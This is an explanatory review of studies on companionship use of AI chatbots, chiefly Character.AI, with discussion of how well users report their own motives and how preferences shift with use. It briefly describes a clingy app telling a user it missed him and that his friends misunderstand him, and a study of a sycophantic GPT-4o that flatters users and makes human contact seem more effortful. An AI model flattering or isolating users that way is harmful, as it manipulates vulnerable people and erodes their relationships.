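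These percentages do not describe ChatGPT use as a whole. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most labels appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But when the accompanying trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice did not clearly produce more emotional talk, so people who want that kind of conversation probably choose voice.

### The Character.AI study

Character.AI exists for talking to characters, so companionship should be easier to find there than on ChatGPT. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the platform for over a month and had talked to at least three characters. Their study, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Participants received $4 for the ten-minute survey, and the 237 who donated chats earned another $20. The team measured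 companionship in three ways.

The first was a direct question: "What is your primary use for character chatbots?" Participants chose productivity, entertainment, curiosity, a "social/relational" use or "other". The researchers counted the social option as companionship, and 11.8% of participants picked it. Its wording may have put some people off. It described chatbots as "a personal, human-like means of interaction with social value", and not many people who chat with a character every night would recognise their chats in that phrase.

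Participants also described their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, which the language model GPT-4o then sorted by type of use. It labelled about 51% of the descriptions as companionship, based on words such as "friend", "therapist" and "romantic partner". One description could count towards several uses, so "friend and tool" was both companionship and productivity. The question may have raised the companionship figure, because it asked about a "relationship" and offered "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples. Anyone who copied "friend" or "partner" counted as a companionship user. The labelling instructions in Zhang and colleagues' year-long follow-up were also broad, treating "helper, adviser, mentor" as partly relational.

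Among people who gave a main use other than companionship, 46.8% still described the chatbot in companionship terms. They made up about four-fifths of everyone who used such terms, because far more people gave another main use than picked companionship. Roughly one in six of those who picked companionship used no such terms.

The third measure came from the donated chats. A language model summarised each session, and GPT-4o then classified the type of use from the summary. Among donors, 92.9% had at least one session classified as companionship.

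The three percentages rise steeply partly because each measure is easier to satisfy than the one before. The first required companionship to be a person's main use, the second required one keyword, and the third required one session. The donors shared about 20 sessions each on average. If each session had a 12% chance of being about companionship, 92% of people with 20 sessions would have at least one (1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.92). So we can't tell from the 92.9% figure whether companionship came up often or once in two years. It does show that people who report another main use often have some companionship in their logs, but their answers can still be true.

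An early version of the paper, based on 244 donors, appears to report shares of donors as shares of sessions. It says that conversations seeking emotional and social support made up 80.3% of all donated sessions, and Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* repeats this as more than 80% of sessions. The paper gives percentages for six topics, and all six match whole numbers of donors to two decimal places. For example, 80.33% is 196 of the 244 donors, 68.03% is 166 and 30.74% is 75. Such a match would be very unlikely if the percentages were shares of the 4,363 sessions. The study almost certainly found that 80% of donors had sought emotional support from a character at least once, which is a much weaker result than the one reported.

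### Who donated their chats

Donors had to install a browser extension and download a file. They chose which conversations to hand over and could delete sensitive passages first, so they might well have left out the conversations that would have interested the researchers most.

Compared with other participants, the 237 who donated their chats were more likely to be single, had used Character.AI for longer, were more willing to confide in chatbots and reported lower wellbeing. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* also describes them as more intensive users, but its table shows that they were less intensive. Donors were about as likely as other participants to have named companionship as their main use, so the gap between 11.8% and 92.9% isn't simply due to companionship seekers donating their chats. However, people who confide readily were more likely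 to donate, which may have raised the 92.9% figure.

The researchers tried to correct for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which estimates who is likely to donate and adjusts the main results accordingly. The correction used age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform, but left out willingness to confide, interaction intensity and wellbeing, although all three predicted who would donate. A Heckman model also works best when it includes a factor that affects donation but not the outcome. Here, every factor in the correction also appears in the model of wellbeing, so the correction relies heavily on assumptions about how the data are distributed.

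The donated chats are also fairly old, as the study period ended in January 2025. The researchers could not know how Character.AI had changed its models or moderation during that period.

### Network size and wellbeing

If the three measures captured the same thing, they should relate to other parts of people's lives in the same way. Zhang and colleagues compared each measure with wellbeing and with the size of a person's close network, meaning the friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters. The coefficients below come from the early version with 244 donors. The chat measure is the share of a donor's sessions that were about companionship.

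| Measure of companionship | Link with network size | Link with wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Main use, chosen from a list | −0.03 | −0.47 |
| Keywords describing the relationship | −0.03 (less certain) | −0.32 |
| Share of donated sessions | 0.00 | −0.27 |

People with fewer confidants were more likely to name companionship as their main use. For each step up in network size, the chance of choosing it fell by about 3 percentage points, a sizeable drop given that only 11.8% chose it. The chats showed no sign of this link.

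This suggests that people's answers contained information that their logs lacked. A man with nobody to confide in and a man with a busy social life may have the same conversation with a chatbot playing a ship's doctor, but only the first is likely to report that he came for company.

The zero in the table is weak evidence for this. In the later version of the paper, the 95% interval around the chat figure runs from −0.12 to 0.12, so with so few donors the study could easily have missed a link of −0.03. Zhang and colleagues also tested each measure in a separate model, but to show that a stated motive adds something to the logs, they would have needed to put both in one model for the same people.

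Among Character.AI users, social network size had almost no link with interaction intensity (0.01), but people with smaller networks were more willing to confide in chatbots (−0.11). A company that tried to identify lonely users by their hours of use would probably miss them.

All three measures of companionship use were associated with lower wellbeing. People who named companionship as their main use scored about half a point lower on the wellbeing questionnaire than people who named something else, the same as the gap between single people and people with partners. The result for the chats is harder to compare with the other two because that measure is a proportion of sessions, while the others are yes or no.

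Heavy use by itself was not associated with lower wellbeing. In the full survey, people with higher interaction intensity reported higher wellbeing (0.26), but this did not hold among the donors (−0.08). The intensity scale includes an item on whether people are proud to tell others that they use character chatbots, so scores may partly reflect cheerfulness or confidence.

The researchers next tested whether the link between intensity and wellbeing differed for people who came mainly for company. For other users, each extra point of intensity went with 0.29 more wellbeing. For companionship seekers, the slope was 0.30 lower, or −0.01. Heavy companionship seekers were therefore about as well off as light ones, although Zhang and colleagues headed this result "The more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being". The gap between companionship seekers and other users widened with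 intensity because the other users' wellbeing was higher at higher intensity.

Among people who came mainly for company, those more willing to confide reported lower wellbeing, with a slope of −0.31 (0.07 − 0.38). Among other users, willingness to confide had little connection with wellbeing (a slope of 0.07). Psychologists usually find the opposite between people, where opening up tends to go with feeling better.

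Both patterns were clear only when the researchers classified people by their stated main use. With the keywords, the adjustments were 0.01 for intensity and −0.11 for self-disclosure, and neither was distinguishable from zero. So classifying people by main use identified the fewest companionship users but was the best way to identify those who were doing badly. People who choose company over fun, curiosity and practical help may need it more than people who put "friend" in a list of keywords.

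People with larger social networks reported higher wellbeing, and the researchers found no evidence that chatbot companionship made up for having a small network. But they measured everything only once, so perhaps unhappy people seek company on Character.AI and it does them no harm. Stanford University's summary states that users with small networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", but a single survey can't show whether their loneliness changed.

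### Role-play as companionship or fiction

The donated chats contain a lot of romance. In the early version, the figures were 68.0% for romantic or intimate role-play and 77.9% for collaborative storytelling; these are probably shares of donors again. Whether any of this is companionship depends on whether the users were speaking for themselves or writing lines for a character.

The summaries in the study's supplement show how hard that is to decide. In one session, filed under emotional and social support, the user asks "a wise and experienced being" for help to overcome timidity, carry on a legacy and face an ongoing conflict. This reads more like a fantasy quest, though the user might have a difficult family business. In another session, filed under storytelling, a prince and a goblin girl who have swapped bodies discuss their feelings for each other. GPT-4o worked from summaries like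 these, most of which begin with what "the user" is doing, so it had little chance of distinguishing the user from a character the user was playing.

The same difficulty affects the study's findings on self-disclosure. Among conversations with high self-disclosure, the model detected suicidal thoughts in 18.0% and emotional distress in 60.8%. Some of those thoughts presumably belonged to characters in a story, and others will have been the user's own. A safety team would have good reason to look at both kinds.

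Other researchers have tried to exclude fiction. OpenAI instructed the model to disregard the story when a user wanted help writing one, and Nguyen and colleagues dropped transcripts that contained only storytelling. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 92.9% would probably have been lower under a similar rule, though nobody can tell by how much.

Romance in the logs also reflects what Character.AI offers. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role-play on the platform, found that only about 5% of popular characters had descriptions of a non-intimate relationship. Most of the others were openly intimate or hinted at intimacy. Each session starts with a greeting from the character that sets the scene, so newcomers who pick a popular character out of curiosity may end up in a romance they did nothing to start.

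Fiction can also meet an emotional need. One Reddit user quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* bonded with parent-like characters and felt "a little healthier and more well" as a result. Another used chatbots to act out situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes. Both users' chat logs might look like family drama, and both could honestly give entertainment as their main use if they enjoyed the chats.

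The man may be confiding in the ship's doctor about his real sister, or he may have invented her along with the ship and be writing a story with the chatbot's help. The transcript could be the same word for word in either case, so a researcher would have to ask him.

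## Why people report their own motives inaccurately

When the man with the ship's doctor says he uses Character.AI for fun, his answer can be wrong in several ways. He may not know what makes him open the app. He may know and find it embarrassing. He may have lost track of how many chats were about his worries, and so misjudge which use is the main one. It is also possible that he is right, and that the researcher who labelled his chats "companionship" is wrong. (Motives also change over time, but these errors are there on the day he answers.)

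A researcher could help distinguish these explanations by asking users again straight after a chat, surveying them with a method that hides each person's answer, or showing them how a model labelled their own logs. The table gives the results each explanation predicts for a group of users who first answered "entertainment".

| Explanation | Asked straight after a chat | Individual answers hidden | Shown their labelled logs |
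|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know their reasons | Some answers change | No change | Surprise, and perhaps a new explanation |
| They are embarrassed | Little change | More people report wanting company | Little surprise |
| They misremember how often they do it | Better estimates | No change | They correct their estimates |
| The label is wrong | No change | No change | They dispute the label |

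### Limited introspection

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own reasons is a fake consumer survey described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In the survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, picked the pair they thought was the best quality and explained their choice. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

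Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason apply a common-sense theory about what would cause such a choice, rather than consulting a memory of their own thinking, so their answers are right when the real cause is easy to notice and sounds plausible. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from a John Updike novel, some with a descriptive passage cut. Those who read the passage reported that it had made the scene more moving, and those who saw it only afterwards predicted that it would have. The passage made no detectable difference, so the readers' reports about themselves were no more accurate than the other students' guesses.

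Fun is a plausible reason for anyone to talk to a chatbot that plays a ship's doctor, so a user could give that reason whether or not fun is what brings him back. A notification at ten o'clock, or the habit of lying in bed with his phone, might matter more but would sound odd as a reason.

Embarrassment is a poor explanation for the stockings result, because Nisbett and Wilson chose tasks in which people had little pride at stake. They also say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. The experiments therefore show that such errors happen, but give little evidence of how often they happen in ordinary life.

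Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to explain choices they had never made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers counted every sign of detection, including remarks made afterwards. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". Participants explained the swapped faces as confidently and in as much detail as the faces they had chosen, and some praised a feature that only the rejected face had.

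But people may notice a swap and not mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes a computer version in which 41 people chose between colour photographs and the program swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps. After the experimenters explained the trick, participants looked at all the pairs and correctly identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported. Nine of the ten people who had reported no swaps said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

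The result was weaker in a second experiment with black-and-white faces, where 23 people later identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps (29%). That is still better than guessing, since they wrongly picked about 9% of the unchanged pairs. Their pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise, when they saw swapped faces, including ones they never reported. The original experiment used a face-to-face card trick, so people may have stayed silent for other reasons, such as not wanting to accuse the experimenter. Choice blindness is probably real for unfamiliar faces but less common than the 2005 figures imply. For survey researchers, the newer result is a warning that people will go along with an account of themselves they know is wrong if correcting it is awkward.

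### When people report their reasons well

Three years later, Ericsson and Simon (1980) published a detailed reply, *Verbal Reports as Data*, in *Psychological Review*, the journal that had carried the stockings experiment. They argue that people can report whatever they were paying attention to if someone asks while it is still in short-term memory. They cite a card-sorting experiment in which people stated a rule before placing each card, and put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In their account, errors arise when people are asked too late, asked to generalise over many occasions, or asked about something they never attended to. People then have to work out an answer instead of remembering one.

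The stockings question was of this kind because the preference for the right-hand side appeared only when the researchers added up 52 choices, and the shoppers may not have thought about it at all. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, makes a related objection. It distinguishes what caused a decision from how the person made it, and argues that only the second is a proper target for introspection. A shopper could correctly report that she compared the knit of all four pairs even if she was wrong about why the right-hand pair appealed to her.

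*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for introspection. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and then rated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. When the choices were between films, the average correlation was 0.57.

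About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. But the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded.

The researchers also tested whether people were only applying common-sense theories to themselves. They showed each participant's choices to an outside observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The participants' own reports had correlations 27% to 78% higher than the observers' guesses, so participants knew something about their choices that observers couldn't infer. Participants described their method less accurately, such as whether they had considered only one attribute. Between 35% and 47% described it fully correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

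These participants had nearly ideal conditions for reporting accurately how they chose. The instructions told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, a table showed them every attribute, and the questions came right after the task. Morris and colleagues warn that people may find it harder to see, or to admit, what influences their social choices.

A typical survey about chatbots offers few of these advantages. When the Character.AI researchers asked for a "primary use", users had to sum up months of conversations without having known they would be asked about them. Because the question was general and came late, users could answer it from a theory about why people use such apps. Asking "What did you want from that conversation?" as the app closes would meet most of Ericsson and Simon's conditions. Researchers could also copy the homes experiment by letting users choose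 repeatedly between characters that differ in warmth, plot and usefulness, then comparing the weights implied by their choices with the weights they report.

Even a late and general question can still be useful, because people can report a purpose more easily than a cause. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own feelings and plans better than an observer does. If the man opens the app intending to tell the doctor about a bad day, he almost certainly knows that this is his intention. He is much less able to say why he has done it every night since March. His stated motive is therefore more reliable as an account of what he wants from a chat than as an explanation of the habit.

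### Embarrassment and the list experiment

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. People overstate how often they vote and understate how much they drink. A chatbot user who fears looking lonely or odd might give "productivity" or "entertainment" as their motive instead of companionship.

One result in the Character.AI survey is evidence against embarrassment explaining much of the gap between users' stated motives and their logs. Nearly half of the people who named some other main use also described their chatbot in companionship terms in the same questionnaire. People hiding an attachment would be unlikely to type "friend" or "romantic partner" in a later answer. They might still find it less embarrassing to have a chatbot friend than to say that company is their *main* reason for using the service. People who are deeply ashamed may also never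 join such a study, in which case their shame distorts the sample more than the answers.

Researchers can estimate concealment with a list experiment, which lets people admit something without revealing their individual answers. They randomly split a sample into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a meal". The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I talk to a chatbot because I want company". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones.

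Any difference between the two groups' averages should come from the sensitive statement. The estimated share of people to whom it applies is

*p* = (average count with five statements) − (average count with four statements)

If the averages were 2.1 and 1.8, the estimate would be 0.3, or 30%. The researchers would also ask a third group the sensitive question directly. If 20% of that group said yes, the 10-percentage-point difference would estimate the share of people who conceal this motive when asked directly.

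The method relies on people counting honestly and on the extra statement not changing how they respond to the others. It also doesn't protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals the secret. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of one person.

A bigger problem is that the harmless statements add variation unrelated to the secret. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1 and each group has *n* people, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(2/*n*). With 500 people in each group, it is about 12 percentage points, so the 10 points of concealment in the example could easily be chance. A margin of 3 points would take about 8,500 people in each group. An ordinary poll is too small for this method to improve on Pew's figure of 4% for companionship, even if the true share were 8%.

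A list experiment separates embarrassment from poor introspection better than most methods do. A man who sincerely believes he talks to a chatbot for fun will leave the companionship statement out of his count, just as he would answer "no" to a direct question. Only people who know they want company but would rather not say so are likely to answer differently. The method can also detect pressure to overstate a motive. Members of a forum for people with AI partners might exaggerate their attachment, and the list estimate would then be lower than the share who say yes when asked directly.

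The surveys of chatbot users described so far asked their questions directly, so their results can't show how many people held back. Many people in the Elon University poll told AI things they kept from others, but people who hide their worries from family may still be honest with a pollster they will never meet.

### Poor memory for amounts

People are also bad at estimating how much they use technology, even when they have no reason to hide it. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined 66 comparisons of logged and self-reported media use from 44 studies, most of them about phones. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.42), which means that reported use accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

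The errors had no consistent direction, so researchers can't correct them by adjusting everyone's total by the same percentage. In 49 comparisons with average logged use, the average estimate was too high in 23, too low in 23 and within 5% in three. Questionnaires on problematic use had an even weaker correlation with logged use, at 0.25. This is less worrying than it may seem, because even half an hour of use a day can cause problems such as lost sleep, but a high score can't substitute for a measure of time.

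Logs contain errors too, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge. Some tracking tools count an app running in the background as active use, and others miss use on a second device. Some of the mismatch between self-reports and logs must therefore come from the logs, though probably the smaller part.

Random errors make real links look weaker. Suppose the true correlation between hours of chatbot use and loneliness were 0.20, and people's errors in estimating their hours were unrelated to their loneliness. If estimates of chatbot use were as poor as those in the meta-analysis, a survey would find a correlation of only about 0.08 (0.38 × 0.20). Many samples would be too small to detect it, and researchers might conclude that heavy use was harmless.

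Errors that depend on mood are worse because they can create the appearance of a link where none exists. If unhappy people overestimate their hours, a survey will show that heavy users are unhappy even if the logs show no such pattern. One study in the meta-analysis found that the size of people's errors was related to their wellbeing.

*Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (2025) hints at the same problem. It compared the social media use that 495 adolescents reported with what a tracking app recorded on their phones. The averages were close, at 1.44 hours a day from memory of the past year and 1.64 from the app, and the gap vanished when the adolescents reported on the tracking period just after it ended. But only the past-year estimate was linked to internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood. The link was tiny (β = 0.05), and a result that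 appears with only one measure can be due to chance. Close averages can also hide individual errors, since overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared people's beliefs about their chatbot use with their logs. It examined requests to settle a subjective personal question, such as whether a relationship is right for the user, rather than hours of use. The 52 participants, who donated about 140,000 prompts, underestimated how often they made such requests.

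People can probably estimate regular chatbot use more accurately than scattered use. Parry and colleagues point out that frequent behaviour that is part of daily life is especially hard to recall. A man who talks to one character for half an hour before bed can make a fair estimate by multiplying, but a woman who asks ChatGPT thirty things a day, two of them about her marriage, has no such routine to base an estimate on.

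These mistakes about quantity can lead to mistakes about motive, because people have to compare amounts to name their "primary use." People tend to judge events as frequent when they come easily to mind, a finding that Ericsson and Simon cite from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. A user may remember one thrilling sea battle more easily than twenty quiet talks about a sister. He could then honestly answer "entertainment" and be wrong about which kind of conversation he has most often, even if he fully understands his motive for each one.

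### When the answer is right and the label is wrong

Sometimes the user's stated motive is accurate, and the model that labelled the chats has misclassified fiction as a relationship. For example, a woman who spends her evenings writing a romance with a chatbot that plays a widowed lighthouse keeper may truthfully call it entertainment, even if the model labels her sessions "companionship".

Role-play is so common on Character.AI that this must explain some of the gap there. It can't explain all of it, because many users used companionship words themselves, although the question partly prompted them. Donors with a larger share of sessions labelled as companionship also tended to have lower wellbeing. That would be surprising if the labels reflected only a taste for romance, although unhappy people may read more romance.

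The obvious test is to show users the labels and ask whether they are fair. Cheng and colleagues did something close to this when they gave each donor a personal report on their use. Donors were often surprised and dissatisfied to learn how much they had asked a chatbot to judge or decide for them, and resolved to do it less. Many of these donors probably accepted the labels, since people who thought they were wrong would have had little reason to change their habits. The researchers also applied the labels cautiously, counting only explicit requests and leaving out messages in which people only described their feelings. A label such as "companionship" takes much more interpretation, so users might dispute it more often.

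Participants' acceptance of a report is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because people in the choice blindness experiments accepted a false account of their own choices and then justified it. A stricter test would give some participants an altered report first and the true one afterward. If they accepted the altered report just as often, their acceptance of the true one would mean very little. Asking about a single session would also help. The woman could mark which lines in last night's transcript she wrote as herself and which as the lighthouse keeper's sweetheart.

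## How motives change through use

A stated motive can be true when a user gives it and out of date a few months later. Suppose three people tell a researcher in January that they use a chatbot for entertainment, and in December that they use it for company. One started regularly telling a character about his day between sea battles in a role-play, and now opens the app mainly for that. Another lost her mother in June. The third kept getting messages from the app saying how much it missed him and how little his friends understood him.

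The man with the sea battles drifted into a new motive without noticing. The bereaved woman's need came from outside, and she might have taken it to a neighbour had one been awake. The man with the clinging app has a preference that the app helped produce. Zhang and colleagues find that more Character.AI users described a companion after a year (217 of 331, up from 173), but all three cases would appear as the same change in a follow-up survey, so the increase can't show which of these happened.

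### Drifting into companionship

People can come to use chatbots for company without ever deciding to look for it. One participant in the interview study *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) created a character to help with a new job in healthcare, and their daily conversations eventually covered more than work. Another began by asking for a cookie recipe and ended up relying on several chatbots for emotional support. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites an older account of how people adopt technology in general, in which they first learn to use it, then build it into their routine, and finally find it personally meaningful.

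Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare the process to making friends at work. A worker who asks a chatbot for help with a tense email may complain about the colleague who made it necessary, and get a sympathetic reply. The worker may then say more, and remember the sympathy the next time something goes wrong.

The largest set of such stories comes from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. For *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts and used a language model to label, among other things, how each relationship began. Only 16.7% of the posts described a beginning. It was accidental in 10.2% of all posts and deliberate in 6.5%, or about 61% and 39% of the posts that described one. The accidental relationships grew out of productivity use (6.6% of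 all posts), entertainment (1.8%) and curiosity (1.5%), although the paper's overview wrongly attributes the whole 10.2% to productivity. The deliberate ones included people looking for a relationship (2.3% of all posts) or for relief from loneliness (1.2%).

These shares are rough. When the team repeated the labelling with a second model, the two models' answers to single-choice questions had an average correlation of only 0.52. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also note that newcomers to the forum repeatedly stress that they never went looking for an AI partner, and some add that they aren't lonely. Members who expect to be mocked would probably rather say they fell for a chatbot they were writing with than say they set out to find a boyfriend.

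Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked people with AI companions about their original intentions in *Large Language Lovers*. They kept 43 of 502 survey responses after removing spam and implausible answers. Respondents could choose several intentions, and 65.1% chose curiosity or entertainment, 46.5% emotional support, 41.9% productivity and 23.3% starting a relationship. None of the 13 people they interviewed had set out to find romance. Some had begun with job applications or work advice, and others with creative writing or role-play.

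Most respondents hadn't planned a relationship, but nearly half had wanted emotional support from the start. Between 30% and 53% of the sample wanted neither, depending on how many of those who planned a relationship also wanted support. The question was about intentions "for seeking an AI Companion", which is hard to answer for someone who wasn't seeking one. The two studies also aren't fully independent, since Lee and colleagues recruited partly from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Everyone was recalling intentions from months earlier.

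A bigger limitation is that both studies looked only at people who had ended up with a companion. They can show how these relationships began, but not how often practical use leads to one. Suppose that 9,800 of 10,000 new users come for practical help and 200 come for company. If 1% of the first group and 30% of the second end up with an AI partner, there will be 98 accidental relationships and 60 deliberate ones. About 62% of the relationships would be accidental, similar to the share on Reddit, even though people who came for company were thirty times as likely to end up with an AI partner.

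Many people never drift. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, describe an experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which participants had seven five-minute chats with a chatbot over three weeks. As time went on, they liked it less and told it less about themselves, and at the end they didn't consider it a friend. The experiment was in 2021, before ChatGPT, and a chatbot that repeats itself gets dull quickly, but it shows that repeated contact isn't enough to create an attachment.

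### Needs that come from outside

There is less evidence on needs that arise from outside events. Some participants in *Intimate Strangers by Design* tied their use to a particular period of need and expected it to fade afterwards. One already no longer needed the chatbot to process what had happened. In the Reddit study, grief was the starting point in about five posts (0.3%). People whose need has passed have little reason to keep posting about their companion, so forum data probably underrepresent them.

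Other needs existed long before people used a chatbot. Six of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed described past trauma, such as the loss of loved ones, and many said that AI met emotional needs that the people around them did not. Their needs stayed the same, though their motive for using a chatbot may have changed when they found that it helped.

Researchers can separate outside causes like these from the chatbot's influence by randomly assigning people to different kinds of conversation.

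### Getting a listener other than the one chosen

The most direct evidence that chatbots change preferences comes from four studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, 1,951 American adults recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI. On average, people expected a human to be more supportive than an AI (*d* = 0.43) but also more judgmental (*d* = 0.71). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

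The first study ended there. In the other two, the researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI or a person, told them which they would be talking to, and had them chat by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners were also participants, and they received the same instructions as the AI, to be supportive and empathetic. After exclusions, 529 people had talked to an AI and 415 to a person.

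People who got the listener they had chosen rated the conversation higher (β from 0.12 for empathy to 0.20 for wanting to continue), but this was entirely due to the people who talked to an AI. Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got one rated their listener's empathy 0.72 points higher and their own satisfaction 1.22 points higher than those who got a human. People who had wanted a human rated the AI no better than a human listener on empathy, enjoyment or wanting to continue. They were somewhat more satisfied with the AI (by 0.52 points), so the "only" in the paper's title is slightly too strong.

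A language model rated the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not the participant had chosen an AI, so the replies don't explain the difference. Wanting to talk to an AI evidently makes similar replies feel warmer.

Afterwards, participants chose a listener for their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect held regardless of which listener people had originally wanted. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that past choices and experiences influence later ones.

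The paper's participant counts show that most of this gap came from people moving towards humans. Of those who talked to an AI for five minutes, about 68% had wanted one beforehand and 70% wanted one next time, which is hardly a change. Of those who talked to a stranger for five minutes, 62% had wanted an AI beforehand and only 45.5% wanted one next time. The two questions weren't worded identically, but a drop of 17 percentage points is too large for that to explain, so talking to a person apparently changed some people's preferences.

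Participants who talked to an AI rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected (*d* = 0.91), and those who talked to a person found that person much less judgmental than they had feared (*d* = 1.02). Part of the change in preference therefore came from learning what each kind of listener was like. But the human listeners were strangers who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57. Participants who had wanted a human got less support from these strangers than they had expected, and might have got more from a friend.

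### A month of daily conversations

The fourth study, by Shi and colleagues, is a further analysis of the month-long OpenAI and MIT trial, not a replication. It refers readers to Fang and colleagues for the trial's full results, and both papers describe 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. The June essay on stumbling into dependence also reports the findings below.

At the start and end of the study, participants said whom they would prefer for venting or talking about personal issues, and they could choose both a chatbot and a human. The table shows the percentage who chose each, by the type of conversation the researchers had assigned.

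| Assigned conversations | Chose a chatbot, day 1 | Chose a chatbot, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People's preferences shifted towards AI after personal conversations and hardly changed after non-personal ones. After adjusting for starting preferences, the odds of choosing a chatbot (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95% interval 2.09 to 4.38). The odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times as high (interval 0.38 to 0.83).

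Preferences also shifted in the open-ended group, where people could talk about anything, although the paper's abstract says they shifted "only when conversations turned personal". The odds of choosing a chatbot were 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group as in the non-personal group. Only 9.6% of the open-ended group's conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. A little personal talk may be enough to shift preferences, or people may grow fonder of a chatbot when they can choose the subject. The open-ended group's result is the most relevant to ordinary ChatGPT users because its use was closest to everyday use.

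The table shows that 31.6% of the personal group chose a chatbot on day 1, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment should have made the groups similar at the start, and with roughly 330 people in each, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Well over half of those who enrolled were not in the final sample, and people who disliked the idea of confiding in a machine may have been especially likely to leave the personal group. The remaining members might then have been more open to changing their minds. Adjusting for starting answers helps but can't fully correct for this.

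The shift was also partial, since 72.3% still chose a human after a month of personal conversations. Nobody checked whom participants actually turned to. Kirk and colleagues' British trial also found an increased desire for AI companionship, but in a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, as described by Guingrich and Graziano, active chatbot users came to like spending time with other people more.

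### Flattery and the effort of talking to people

A chatbot can also change preferences by making the alternatives look worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using five studies with 3,075 participants. They compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which actively affirmed users' views, with a neutral version that presented several perspectives without taking sides. A second pass removed any remaining validation from the neutral version's replies.

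In the first study, people wanted emotional support (*d* = 0.77) and validation (*d* = 0.64) more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, people who discussed a personal problem with the flattering AI felt they had received more of both than people who talked to the neutral one. The practical advice seemed about equally good.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to for advice, such as a friend or partner. They then discussed a problem with one of the two AIs and predicted how the same conversation would go with that person. Those who had talked to the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). An effect of 0.18 is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had talked to the flattering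 AI would expect more effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The fourth study randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of three AIs or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The gap between how inclined people were to ask the AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller (on a 7-point scale) among those with the flattering AI than among those with the neutral one. Those with the flattering AI were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). But they spent about as much time with other people, felt no less understood by them, and their mood was no worse.

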